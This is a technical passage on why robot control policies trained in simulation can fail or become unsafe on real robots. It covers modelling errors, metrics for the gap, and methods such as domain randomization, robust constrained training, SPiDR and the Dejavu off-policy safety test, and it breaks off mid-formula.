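When a real robot's foot or gripper touches something, the materials deform, the friction changes with speed, and the contact can switch between sticking, slipping and letting go. To save computing time, simulators usually treat the contact as a few points with a simplified law of friction. A policy trained in such a simulator may learn to grip a glass with just enough force to hold it there, and then drop a glass in a real kitchen because the same force is too weak.

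Legged robots are especially sensitive to these errors. If a foot grips in the simulator but slides on the real floor, the body is not where it would have been in simulation, and the next foot may land too late to prevent a fall. Tan and colleagues explain that each change of contact can change the robot's trajectory, which magnifies small errors.

Collisions are hard to model for the same reason. *CLASH* (2026) describes a method that learns a correction to simulated collisions from about ten real ones. Policies trained by reinforcement learning with the corrected simulator succeeded twice as often at a task that required a series of pushes. This suggests the original collision model had caused many of the failures.

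Simulators also simplify shapes. For example, a table may have a lip that its digital model lacks, so a robot arm that passes just under the simulated table hits the real one.

### Motors and batteries

Many simulated motors instantly deliver any force the policy commands, but real motors take time to respond and have limits. Tan and colleagues found that the turning force, or torque, of their robot's motors levelled off at high currents. Before they modelled this in the simulator, the real robot often sank to its feet or could not lift them, although the same controller worked in simulation.

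Battery voltage drops under load and with age, which lowers the available torque. A robot that jumps a gap with a fresh battery may fall short with an old one. Manufacturers also place their own controllers between the policy and the motor, often with filters and protective limits that outsiders cannot inspect. As a result, the same commands produce different paths in simulation and on the robot. *EIDA* (2026), a study of robot navigation, lists drift, overshooting in turns and collisions as possible consequences.

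Hwangbo and colleagues measured how much the motor model matters. Their robot, ANYmal, has 12 joints with springs built into the drives, and no sufficiently accurate equations exist for them. The researchers collected more than a million samples from the joints in less than four minutes and trained a small neural network to predict a joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. When the robot walked under its trained policies, the network's average error was 0.97 newton metres. The average error of an ideal motor model was 5.74 newton metres, about a seventh of the joint's maximum torque of 40 newton metres.

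Hwangbo and colleagues trained walking policies with three different motor models and otherwise the same procedure. With the learned model, the robot walked for five minutes without a failure. With either the ideal model or a model that engineers had built from equations and tuned for more than a week, it could not take a single step without falling. Its limbs shook violently in both cases, and the researchers think these two models probably failed to account for various delays.

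### Delay

On a real robot, a command takes time to reach the motor, and a sensor reading takes time to come back. Tan and colleagues measured this delay on their robot by sending a brief pulse to a motor and timing how long its movement took to register. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the microcontroller that drives the motors and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that runs the policy. The standard version of their simulator had no delay.

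Delayed readings can make an otherwise good correction harmful. Suppose a robot has been leaning by 1 degree, and at each step the policy corrects the lean by exactly the amount it reads. With fresh readings, the lean is gone after one step. If every reading is one step old, the lean in the following steps is 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, and this pattern repeats, so the robot rocks back and forth forever. A policy that corrects 20% more strongly still works with fresh readings, but with old ones the rocking grows until the robot falls.

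For a wheeled robot, the danger lies in the distance it covers before it starts to brake. With speed $v$, delay $\tau$ and deceleration $b$, the stopping distance is

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With the speed and brakes from the staircase example ($v = 1.5$ and $b = 1$), the delivery robot needs 1.125 metres to stop if its brakes respond immediately. Suppose a policy trained in a simulator with no delay has learned to start braking 1.175 metres from an obstacle, which leaves 5 centimetres to spare. The real robot's brakes take 50 milliseconds to respond, and in that time it travels 7.5 centimetres at full speed. It then has only 1.10 metres left to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.22 metres per second.

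Errors of this kind add up. If the floor is also slightly more slippery than in the simulator and the robot slows by only 0.9 metres per second every second, it hits the obstacle at about 0.52 metres per second. An engineer comparing simulated and real driving on an open floor would not notice either error.

Engineers can measure a delay and add it to the simulator, as Tan and colleagues did by feeding the policy old readings. However, the delay on a real robot varies because the computer does not always work at the same speed. Making decisions less often has a similar effect. In simulated tests for *NavRL++* (2026), a framework for robot navigation, a policy that made five decisions a second did only slightly worse than usual, but at two a second its success rate dropped significantly. At that rate, the delivery robot would travel up to 75 centimetres before it reacted to anything new.

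### Sensors, objects and people

Simulators often imitate sensor noise by adding a random number to each reading, always drawn from the same normal distribution. Real errors depend on distance, surface, light and motion, and they persist from one reading to the next. Depth cameras, for example, lose data at the edges of objects. A policy trained with this simulated noise can learn to ignore errors that cancel out over a few readings, but this makes it slow to react when a table leg is missing from several readings in a row.

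*NavRL++* estimates the effect of differences between simulators and real robots by disturbing a policy trained in a clean simulation. Perception failures did the most damage, cutting the success rate by more than 5% at every difficulty level. All the disturbances together cut it by more than 10%, and by more than 15% among dense obstacles. The disturbances were also simulated, so the figures measure the policy's sensitivity to them rather than how often real sensors fail.

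The parts of a real robot also run at different speeds. In the *GLST* (2026) experiments with Spot, a four-legged robot, the policy made ten decisions a second but received a new map of the ground's height only five times a second. According to the paper, differences between simulation and reality can lead to wrong estimates of where the robot can walk. On stairs or near a ditch, a wrong estimate can cause the robot to step off the edge.

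People are harder to simulate than objects. In most simulators they move in fixed patterns and react to the robot in simple ways, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about them. If simulated pedestrians always step out of the way, a delivery robot can learn to drive straight at them, because that route is the fastest and is not penalized. In a real corridor, someone looking at a phone may not step aside, and the robot could hit them.

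Even safety features can make a real robot behave differently from its simulated version. Engineers often give a real robot virtual walls it may not cross, or a procedure that slows it to a stop when it loses its connection. The simulator usually has neither, so the policy has never learned what to do when one takes effect.

### Training seeks out the simulator's mistakes

Training in simulation can remove the safety margin that protects a robot from the simulator's errors. A robot that brakes later finishes sooner and earns more reward, so training moves the braking point closer to the obstacle. Eventually, a delay of just 50 milliseconds that the simulator doesn't model is enough to cause a collision. The same delay would have been harmless earlier in training, when the robot braked farther from the obstacle.

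Some policies depend on movements that are impossible in the real world. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Abhishek Kadian and colleagues in which policies took shortcuts through space that a robot cannot cross. A physical robot attempting such a shortcut would collide with an obstacle.

Choosing among finished policies has a similar effect. Suppose that 100 controllers would all score 10 on the robot, and that each simulated score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best simulated score will be about 12.5, but that controller will still score 10 on the robot. Researchers commonly choose which policies to deploy by their simulated scores, so the deployed policies' simulated scores are likely to be too high.

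The problem is most visible in learned simulators, neural networks that predict a robot's next state and then take their own predictions as input. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt this kind of simulator for ANYmal from a published recording of 200 seconds of walking. Policies trained in the rebuilt simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes when Singh ran them in a conventional physics simulator.

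The recording contained no falls, so the network had no examples of falling to learn from. The policies had also moved into states and commands six to eight times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy that walked well. In another of Singh's simulators, a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed the reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode after one step. Earlier in training, an episode had lasted 228 steps.

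Singh's single-author audit compares one simulator with another and uses no physical robot. The audit is good evidence of how training exploits a simulator's errors, but it does not measure the gap between a simulator and a real ANYmal.

A more detailed simulator does not necessarily solve the problem. *EIDA* cites research in which simple models of motion, fitted to recordings of a real robot, prepared navigation policies better than a slower, more detailed simulation did. The simulator has to be right about what the task depends on, such as how far the robot rolls after a stop command.

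### Policies on physical robots

Tan and colleagues ran one of the early controlled tests of simulator quality, on a four-legged robot called Minitaur. A policy trained in the standard simulator learned to walk slowly, but the real robot fell immediately when it used that policy. The researchers then added a better motor model and the measured delays to the simulator. With a policy trained in this improved simulator, the real robot galloped at 1.18 metres per second, compared with 1.34 in simulation, without further learning.

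To find out which change mattered, they trained 100 controllers for a trotting gait in each of three setups: the standard simulator, the standard simulator with random pushes, and the improved simulator with random pushes. They took the three controllers with the highest simulated return from each group and ran each three times on the robot. All the chosen controllers did well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator did comparably well on the robot. Random pushes make a policy sturdier, but here they could not make up for the standard simulator's wrong motor model and missing delay.

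Simulation results could also be misleading about which policy was better. Controllers that received 12 sensor values earned more reward in simulation than controllers that received four, but they did worse on the robot. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between simulated and real readings, since a real combination of values is less likely to resemble one from training when the policy receives more of them. With four values and randomized physics, the robot stayed upright in all nine runs.

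The results for ANYmal were stronger. It ran at 1.5 metres per second, against 1.58 in simulation, and a separate policy got it back on its feet from all nine positions the researchers put it in. Hwangbo and colleagues used their policies for more than three months, during which the robot gained about 2 kilograms of equipment and a drive with a much stiffer spring. They report that the policies kept working well but do not say how many times the robot fell in those months. The five-minute test alone could not rule out frequent falls, since a robot that falls every 100 seconds on average has a 5% chance of getting through five minutes without falling.

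Zero-shot transfer has since become common. Aljalbout and colleagues list quadrupeds that cross difficult terrain, two-legged robots, robot hands, assembly tasks, and racing drones that beat human champions. In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026), a policy that softens falls and gets the robot back up was transferred directly from the simulator to a Unitree G1 humanoid with a depth camera. As and colleagues report that their policies met the safety constraints on two physical robots without further training on either.

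Success rates on tasks that depend on contact still fall sharply between simulation and real robots. *UniBYD* (2025), a study of robot hands, reports success rates above 95% in simulation and an average of 62% on the real robot. The paper calls its policy inherently safe because training kept the commands within the joint limits. That prevents extreme movements, but a hand can drop or crush an object without reaching any joint limit.

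In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target. They tested each policy in 60 episodes on the real arm, with boxes of different weights on three surfaces, and averaged the results over three training runs. Policies trained with randomly varied mass and friction succeeded 93% of the time in simulation and 69% on the real arm. When the weight inside the box could also be off-centre, they succeeded 68% of the time in simulation and 32% on the real arm. Letting the policy estimate the physical properties from its recent movements helped in most cases, but the best of these methods succeeded in only 48% of real episodes when the weight could be off-centre.

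In these experiments a failure usually means an unfinished task. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) is closer to a test of safety, because a robot that fails can fall into a hole. A Go2W, a four-legged robot with wheels, had to retreat when the ground collapsed beneath it. The paper compares three methods trained in simulation, using four kinds of collapse and five trials of each kind. One method learned the retreat as part of its policy, and in three of the four kinds it succeeded on average in more than four trials out of five. The other two relied on a separate estimator to detect the collapse and command a retreat. One failed most of its trials in every kind of collapse, and the other almost never succeeded in two of the four kinds.

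The experiment shows that a policy's response to danger can transfer from the simulator to the real world. But the policy had trained on this hazard, because the designers had put collapsing ground into the simulator. Five trials also allow only rough conclusions, because a method that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

### Measuring the gap

Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy $\pi$ as its score in simulation minus its score in reality,

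$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi),$$

where $\psi$ can be any measure of performance, as long as it is the same in both places. When $\psi$ is the return, a positive gap means that the robot does worse in reality. When $\psi$ is the cost, a negative gap means that the robot is less safe in reality, so the sign is the opposite of that of the safety generalization gap.

Aljalbout and colleagues instead use the absolute difference in return, which doesn't show whether the robot did better or worse than in simulation. The Minitaur robot trotted at about 0.50 metres per second in simulation and 0.60 on a real floor. The absolute difference in speed would be the same if the robot had slowed down by that amount.

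A policy's return can be nearly the same in the simulator and the real world even when its cost is very different. The delivery robot earns its usual reward of 10 per parcel, minus 0.01 per step, and takes ten steps a second. Suppose a trip takes 30 seconds in the simulator and 31 in the real building. The cost budget allows 10 collisions in 1,000 trips.

| | Simulation | Real building | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
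| Return per trip | 7.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Collisions in 1,000 trips | 2 | 40 | −38 |

The return falls by less than 2%, but the robot collides 20 times as often and exceeds its budget fourfold. A delay missing from the simulator can easily produce this pattern, because a robot that brakes too late collides more often but still arrives on time.

Researchers also commonly measure whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. Kadian and colleagues introduced the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the simulated and real scores of several policies. It helps engineers choose which of two designs to build. But if three policies succeed in 95%, 90% and 85% of simulated trials and in 65%, 60% and 55% of real ones, the correlation is 1 even though each policy's success rate drops by 30 percentage points.

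*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared five policies in a simulator and on a low-cost robot arm. Their ranking in the simulator matched their ranking on the real arm, but the simulator overstated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. Four of the policies had learned from demonstrations and the fifth was a language-model agent, so the result does not come from reinforcement learning. It still shows that a simulator can rank policies correctly while underestimating how often they will fail on a real robot.

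Engineers who cannot yet run a new policy on the robot can use the replay error. They take a recording of the real robot, repeat its actions in the simulator, and average the squared distance between the simulated and the recorded states:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2.$$

This covers only the situations in the recording. In an audit, Singh adjusted copies of a working learned simulator to fit the conventional physics simulator better. All 18 copies he tested predicted recorded walking more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. But in 13 of them, most of the policies he trained failed to walk properly. A recording of good walking leaves out many of the states a policy passes through while it learns.

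A different check worked better. Singh took a policy known to walk well, ran it in each simulator, and recorded how well it followed its commands. Ranking the simulators by this score came much closer to ranking them by how well the policies trained in them walked. The check requires a trusted policy. It was also tested only on variants of a single simulator, so it may work less well on others.

### What a success rate leaves out

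The success rate is the most common measure in experiments on physical robots, but its implications for safety depend on how success is defined. If any collision counts as a failure, a success rate of 62% means that the robot collided in at most 38% of trials, and possibly in none if it stopped whenever it got stuck. If a robot can bump into a chair, carry on and still succeed, the success rate gives no upper limit on how often it collides.

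Most tasks in Hickok's benchmark include a safety rule in the score. The episode fails if the arm moves another object by more than an inch and the object stays out of place for five seconds. An arm can therefore knock something aside without failing if it pushes the object back in time.

A perfect success rate can also hide a narrow safety margin. *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) reports that a small electric vehicle trained only in simulation avoided the obstacles in all its real trials. However, its path varied more from side to side than in the simulator, and the researchers had limited its speed to 0.3 metres per second. At that speed, a delay of 50 milliseconds adds only 1.5 centimetres to the stopping distance, so the trials are weak evidence of how the same policy would perform at walking pace.

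Engineers sometimes raise a policy's success rate by relaxing a limit. ANYmal's policy for getting up after a fall succeeded on its first attempt on the real robot, but it reached 100% only after the researchers loosened the constraints on joint speed. That was reasonable for a robot alone on a laboratory floor, but near a person, faster legs could be more dangerous than a failure to get up.

Return is also a poor substitute for a count of accidents. In the audit of learned simulators, two sets of policies that stood still and ignored every command ranked third and fourth out of nine by return, ahead of some that tried to walk and fell. In the experiment with the box, the policy with the highest return on the real arm succeeded in 82% of episodes, while another with a slightly lower return succeeded in 92%. The policy with the higher return finished its successful pushes sooner and left the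 box closer to the target when it failed.

To judge safety, readers need to know how many falls and collisions occurred, how fast or forceful each one was, and how many hours or trips the count covers. This data is harder to collect on real robots than in simulation. A simulator records every collision exactly, but a real robot may have no sensor where it was hit, so researchers have to film the trials or add instruments.

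## Preparing and testing a policy before deployment

Before a policy runs on a real system, engineers can train it to tolerate errors in the simulator and test whether the finished policy is safe in the environment where it will run. The training methods depend on assumptions about the simulator, and the tests need large amounts of data from the real system.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization is the usual way to prepare a policy for uncertain conditions. Josh Tobin and colleagues used the term in a 2017 paper on transferring neural networks from simulation to the real world. In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues applied the idea to robot control by randomizing the simulator's dynamics, the physical quantities that determine how things move.

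For the delivery robot, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Engineers list the quantities they are unsure of and choose a range for each, such as a floor friction of 0.4 to 1.0 and a brake delay of 0 to 60 milliseconds.
2. The training program draws values at random from these ranges and sets up a simulator for each draw.
3. The current policy runs in all the simulators, usually in parallel.
4. The learning algorithm pools the runs and changes the policy to raise the average return. If there is a cost budget, it also tries to keep the average cost within the budget.
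5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the policy stops improving. The engineers then freeze the policy and install it on the robot.

If $\xi$ stands for one draw of the values and $\mu$ for the distribution they come from, the policy solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[J(\pi;\xi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[J_c(\pi;\xi)\right] \le d.$$

Training a policy in several different simulators makes it harder for the policy to exploit the quirks of any one of them. For example, if some simulators include a brake delay, a robot that brakes at the last possible moment will collide in those simulators, so it learns to brake earlier.

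However, as in the ramp example, a policy can meet this average constraint and still exceed its budget in the one building where it runs. That building may also differ from every simulator in the set.

Training over wider parameter ranges doesn't always help. As and colleagues trained policies for a simulated race car and widened the range of a throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can drive, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policies still exceeded their cost budget in the test simulator, which included forces between tyres and ground that the training simulators left out. Varying the throttle does not reproduce those forces.

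### Requiring safety in every model

A robust constrained Markov decision process takes the worst-case criterion over a set of models, which García and Fernández's survey applied to the return, and extends it to the cost. The policy has to stay within its budget under every transition model in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi;p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi;p) \le d.$$

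If the real building is in the set, a policy that meets the constraint is within budget there.

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) builds the set around one nominal model, such as a simulator. For every state and action, the set includes all transition probabilities within a distance $\rho$ of the nominal ones. If $\rho$ is 0.05 in total variation, and the simulator gives the robot a 1% chance of slipping when it brakes, the policy has to allow for a chance of up to 6%.

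Such problems are hard to solve because the self-adjusting penalty $\lambda$ can fail. In an ordinary constrained problem, the right penalty leads to the best policy within the cost limit because the possible visit counts $x(s,a)$ form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two policies' counts is also the counts of some policy. In the robust problem, each policy has its own worst-case model, so the counts come from different models. Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025) explain in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* that the set may then no longer be convex, and that no penalty may give the right answer. The worst model for return can also differ from the worst model for cost. For example, a slippery floor may cause the most collisions, while a thick carpet causes the latest deliveries.

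Satheesh and colleagues' algorithm reduces the largest constraint violation when there is one and otherwise improves the main objective, so it needs no penalty weight to trade one off against the other. They also compare how much data various algorithms need to guarantee a result within a given error. Halving the permitted error multiplies the data by about four for an ordinary constrained problem, but by at least 16 for the robust constrained algorithms they compare, including their own. Their guarantee assumes that the system can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever the policy, which is not true of a robot that breaks when it falls down the stairs.

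Ganguly and Ghosh bring the factor back down to four for problems with a finite number of states and actions. However, their bound on the amount of data grows with the fifth power of the length of a run, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 32.

They also prove that the best robust policy may need memory. In a version of their example, a robot does two tasks on each trip. Chance decides whether the first is a delivery or a safety inspection, and the robot chooses the second. Each delivery earns a reward of 1, and the robot must average at least one inspection per trip. A robot with memory can choose whichever task it has not yet done, so every trip includes one of each.

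A robot without a memory has to choose an inspection with some fixed probability. If the first task is a delivery exactly half the time, choosing an inspection half the time gives the same averages as the robot with a memory. But if the uncertainty set allows any probability of a delivery from 0.4 to 0.6, the robot may get only 0.4 inspections per trip from the first task, so it has to choose an inspection 60% of the time. In the worst case for reward, it averages 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 deliveries per trip, compared with 1 for the robot with a memory.

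The worst-case requirement can also make a policy overcautious. Suppose the delivery robot has 1.125 metres in which to stop, and the uncertainty set includes floors on which it decelerates at between 0.3 and 1 metre per second squared. It could safely drive at 1.5 metres per second on the best floor, but only at about 0.82 on the worst. If it cannot tell the floors apart, it has to drive at the lower speed everywhere, so its trips take nearly twice as long as necessary on the best floor.

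Letting the probabilities vary separately for each state and action makes this worse. The worst case can then combine a slippery floor at every corner with weak brakes in front of every staircase, even if no real building is like that. Researchers accept this because the alternative is much harder to compute. Ganguly and Ghosh note that without some such independence, finding the best policy is NP-hard even without a safety constraint, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

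### Penalising disagreement among simulators

SPiDR, a method from As and colleagues, uses ordinary domain randomization but adds a penalty to the cost. The penalty is based on a bound that relates a policy's real cost to its cost in simulation.

At each step, a simulator may put the robot in a slightly different state from the one it would reach in reality. Let $D_\xi(s,a)$ be the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real next states, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the simulated states to match the real ones. If the simulated robot always stops at 2.00 metres and the real one at 2.05 metres, the distance is 0.05 metres. Let $L$ be a limit on how quickly the expected future cost changes with the state, so that an error of size $D$ changes it by at most $LD$. Adding up these errors over a run gives

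$$J_c(\pi;\text{real}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[J_c(\pi;\xi) + L\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\left[\gamma D_\xi(s_0,a_0) + \gamma^2 D_\xi(s_1,a_1) + \dots\right]\right].$$

For example, suppose $L$ is 2 per metre, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and every simulator is wrong by 1 millimetre at each step. The errors add at most $2 \times 0.001 \times 99 \approx 0.2$ to the cost, so a policy with an average simulated cost of 0.7 has a real cost of at most 0.9. With errors of 1 centimetre, the real cost could be as high as 2.7.

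The simulation lemma, as derived earlier, uses the largest error anywhere, but this bound counts errors only in the states the policy visits in simulation. A policy can therefore lower its bound by avoiding situations the simulators model badly.

Engineers cannot calculate $D_\xi$ without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among $n$ simulators. Each simulator predicts the next state from the same state and action, and the program adds up the variances of the predictions:

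$$v(s,a) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}),$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the value of the $j$-th state variable in simulator $i$'s prediction. Suppose the delivery robot brakes, and four simulators predict speeds of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres per second. The variance is 0.0125. When the robot cruises along a level corridor, all four might predict 1.5 metres per second, and the variance is zero.

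Training then takes place as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of simulators in which to run the policy, and $n$ further simulators for each of them.
2. At each step, the policy chooses an action. The main simulator calculates the next state, the reward and the cost $c$.
3. The $n$ other simulators predict the next state from the same starting point, and the program calculates $v$.
4. The program records $c + \lambda v$ as the cost of the step, where $\lambda$ is a weight that the engineers choose. (It is separate from the self-adjusting price on cost.)
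5. A standard constrained algorithm trains the policy on these records with the original budget $d$.

With $\lambda = 40$, the braking step in the example would incur an extra penalty of 0.5, so the robot would learn to avoid braking when the simulators predict different results.

In the three simulated tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of simulators, $n$, eight were enough to keep the policy within budget. Using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

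### The guarantee and its assumptions

As and colleagues prove that if the penalty always covers the discrepancy term in the bound, every policy whose penalised cost is within budget is also within budget on the real system. They assume that the discrepancies are finite, that the limit $L$ holds for every policy, and that at least one policy can meet the penalised budget.

$L$ exists only if the expected future cost changes gradually with the state. This is a substantial assumption, because at the top of a staircase a difference of one centimetre can determine whether the robot stops or falls. Random variation in the robot's motion makes the change more gradual, but $L$ may still be very large.

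A second theorem relates the true discrepancy to the disagreement. With high probability,

$$\max_\xi D_\xi(s,a) \le C_1 v(s,a) + C_2\,\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}} + \frac{C_4}{n}.$$

The last two terms shrink as $n$ grows, but the term with $\epsilon$ does not. Here $\epsilon$ limits how far the real system, and each simulator, may be from the mixture of all the simulators. The theorem measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real system can reach a next state that none of the simulators predicts. The theorem also requires a bounded state space and simulator predictions that vary by at least some minimum amount everywhere.

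Engineers do not know the constants, so they have to choose $\lambda$ by experiment. In simulation, As and colleagues first measure the typical size of $v$ and pick values of $\lambda$ that make the penalty about as large as the cost. They then try the largest value on the real system and lower it step by step until the real cost is close to the budget. If the first value is large enough, even the first real run is safe. But engineers cannot tell from simulation whether it is large enough, so they have to judge how accurate their simulator is.

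### Results on robots and in simulation

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained each policy only in simulation, then evaluated it in five real-world trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

The car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The cost of a collision was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed quadrupled the cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It received a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, because excessive joint motion can make the legs hit each other.

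SPiDR's policies stayed within budget on both robots, but policies trained with ordinary domain randomization did so only in simulation and greatly exceeded the budget on the real robots. On the car, the domain-randomized policies also earned less reward because they often overshot the target, which SPiDR avoided by driving more slowly. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. The cost comparison on the Go1 had the same outcome when the researchers used PPO instead of their usual learning algorithm.

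RAMU, an earlier robust method that trains with pessimistic estimates in a single simulator, followed the commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1, and the robot fell in the rest. SPiDR's policies completed every trial without a fall. As and colleagues acknowledge that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomization.

They also tried a simpler approach on the real car, training with a lower budget in simulation. Budgets of 7.5 and 0 reduced the real cost, but not to the intended level. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the budget even in simulation. Lowering the budget adds the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR adds more where the simulators disagree.

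The researchers used six simulated tasks. In five, the test varied at least one quantity that training had kept fixed, such as the length of a pole that the policy had to balance. In the sixth, the race car task, the test added the missing tyre forces. SPiDR met the budget in all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomization and training in a single simulator failed in all six.

### Errors that all the simulators share

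Comparing simulators' predictions cannot reveal an effect that all the simulators omit. If none of them includes a glass door, they all predict that the robot will roll through the doorway. Their predictions do not differ, so there is no penalty, and the real robot hits the glass. As and colleagues recognise this problem when they explain their assumption about a minimum variation, noting that if all the predictions coincide, the variance "trivially underestimates any model mismatch".

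Disagreement between simulators can also be uninformative when it isn't zero. In the earlier example with two actions, every simulator underestimates the chance of entering a costly state by the same small amount. The predictions vary because the outcome is random, but their variance is about 0.25 for both actions and is unrelated to the error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the penalised problem leads to a safe policy only if $\lambda$ is about 3.96. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the policy sometimes takes the more costly action and exceeds the real budget, and if it is noticeably larger, no policy meets the penalised budget. The simulators give an engineer no information about the right value.

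The race car experiment provides some evidence to the contrary. All its training simulators lacked tyre forces, yet SPiDR was the only method that met the budget when the test included them. This is probably because the simulators disagreed most during fast or abrupt driving, when tyre forces also matter most. In a pole-balancing task, the researchers found that disagreement grew with the strength of the action and peaked when the pole was near its unstable upright position. The penalty can therefore protect against an omitted effect if it causes harm in situations where other uncertainties already make the simulators disagree, but not against a glass door at the end of a quiet, level corridor, where they have little reason to disagree.

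The penalty also covers only errors in how the state changes, not sensor errors. In one simulated experiment, SPiDR kept a policy within budget while it controlled a pole using camera images. But SPiDR still computed the penalty from the pole's exact position in the simulator, and the test changed the physics rather than the camera, so the result does not show how well the method would work with faulty perception.

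### How many trials a direct test needs

Even after careful training, engineers are still unsure whether a particular policy is safe in a particular building. They can run the policy there and count its failures, but ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of trials.

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level makes this chance equal to 0.05:

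$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For a delivery robot whose trips take 30 seconds, the rule gives the following limits.

| Trips without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8 hours |
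| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 250 hours |

A policy that completes ten trials without a fall, as SPiDR's policies did on the Go1, could still fall in about a quarter of trials. Testing a policy against a failure limit of 1 in 10,000 trips requires about 30,000 trips if there are no failures, and about 47,000 if there is one.

The calculation assumes that the trips are independent and that conditions stay the same. Thirty thousand trips in one building provide little evidence about how the policy will behave in the next. If the engineers retrain the policy after a failure, the policy is new and they have to start counting again. The trial trips also expose people to the policy before anyone knows whether it is safe.

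### Testing a candidate on another policy's data

An off-policy safety test avoids this exposure by using data from a policy that is already running. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents such a test, called Dejavu. It requires a safe policy already operating in the real environment (the incumbent) and a policy trained in simulation to replace it (the candidate). Only the incumbent acts during the test.

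The method reweights the incumbent's records to estimate how the candidate would have performed. Suppose the incumbent takes a shortcut on 10% of its trips and collides on 5% of those but only 1% of the others, for an overall collision rate of 1.4%. If the candidate would take the shortcut on 20% of trips, the method doubles the weight on the shortcut trips and multiplies the weight on the others by $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.89$. The weighted collision rate is $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.89 \approx 1.8\%$, which is the candidate's true rate even though it has never driven the robot.

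Over several steps, the weights multiply. Let $\pi$ be the incumbent and $\tilde\pi$ the candidate. For a recorded run of $H$ steps, Dejavu calculates

$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, w_t\, c_t, \qquad \text{where} \qquad w_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\pi(a_i|s_i)}.$$

The average of $X$ over many runs approaches the candidate's expected cost over $H$ steps. Dejavu adds an allowance for the highest possible cost after those $H$ steps.

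The probability of a run depends on the policy's choices and the building's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio. The test therefore doesn't need a model of the building, and an inaccurate simulator cannot make an unsafe candidate look safe. It can only produce poor candidates, which fail the test or need more data to pass.

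However, the candidate has to stay close to the incumbent. Suppose that at each of ten steps the candidate always takes an action that the incumbent takes half the time. The ratio is 2 at each step, so the weight after ten steps is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Only about one in 1,024 of the incumbent's runs contains the candidate's sequence of actions, and there is a 38% chance that it never occurs in 1,000 recorded runs. If the incumbent never takes an action, no amount of data from the incumbent can show what that action would do. Records from a fixed insulin dosing rule, for instance, provide no evidence about doses that the rule never recommends.

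Dejavu deals with this by penalizing differences between the candidate's and the incumbent's action probabilities during training in simulation, and by capping the weights during the test. The cap in the experiments was about 2.72. A ratio of 1.01 at every step would reach that cap after about 100 steps, but in practice ratios above and below 1 partly offset each other.

### Knowing when to stop

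If engineers run a standard 5% test after every batch of data and stop at the first pass, an unsafe candidate policy has many chances to pass by luck. Earlier safety tests, such as one by Philip Thomas and colleagues from 2015, fix the amount of data in advance. Dejavu uses a bound that remains valid whenever the engineers stop.

The method works like a series of bets. Dejavu divides $X$ by its largest possible value to get a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, and expresses the cost limit on the same scale as $m$. It starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each run that $Y$ will be below $m$. After the run, it multiplies the capital by

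$$1 + b\,(m - Y),$$

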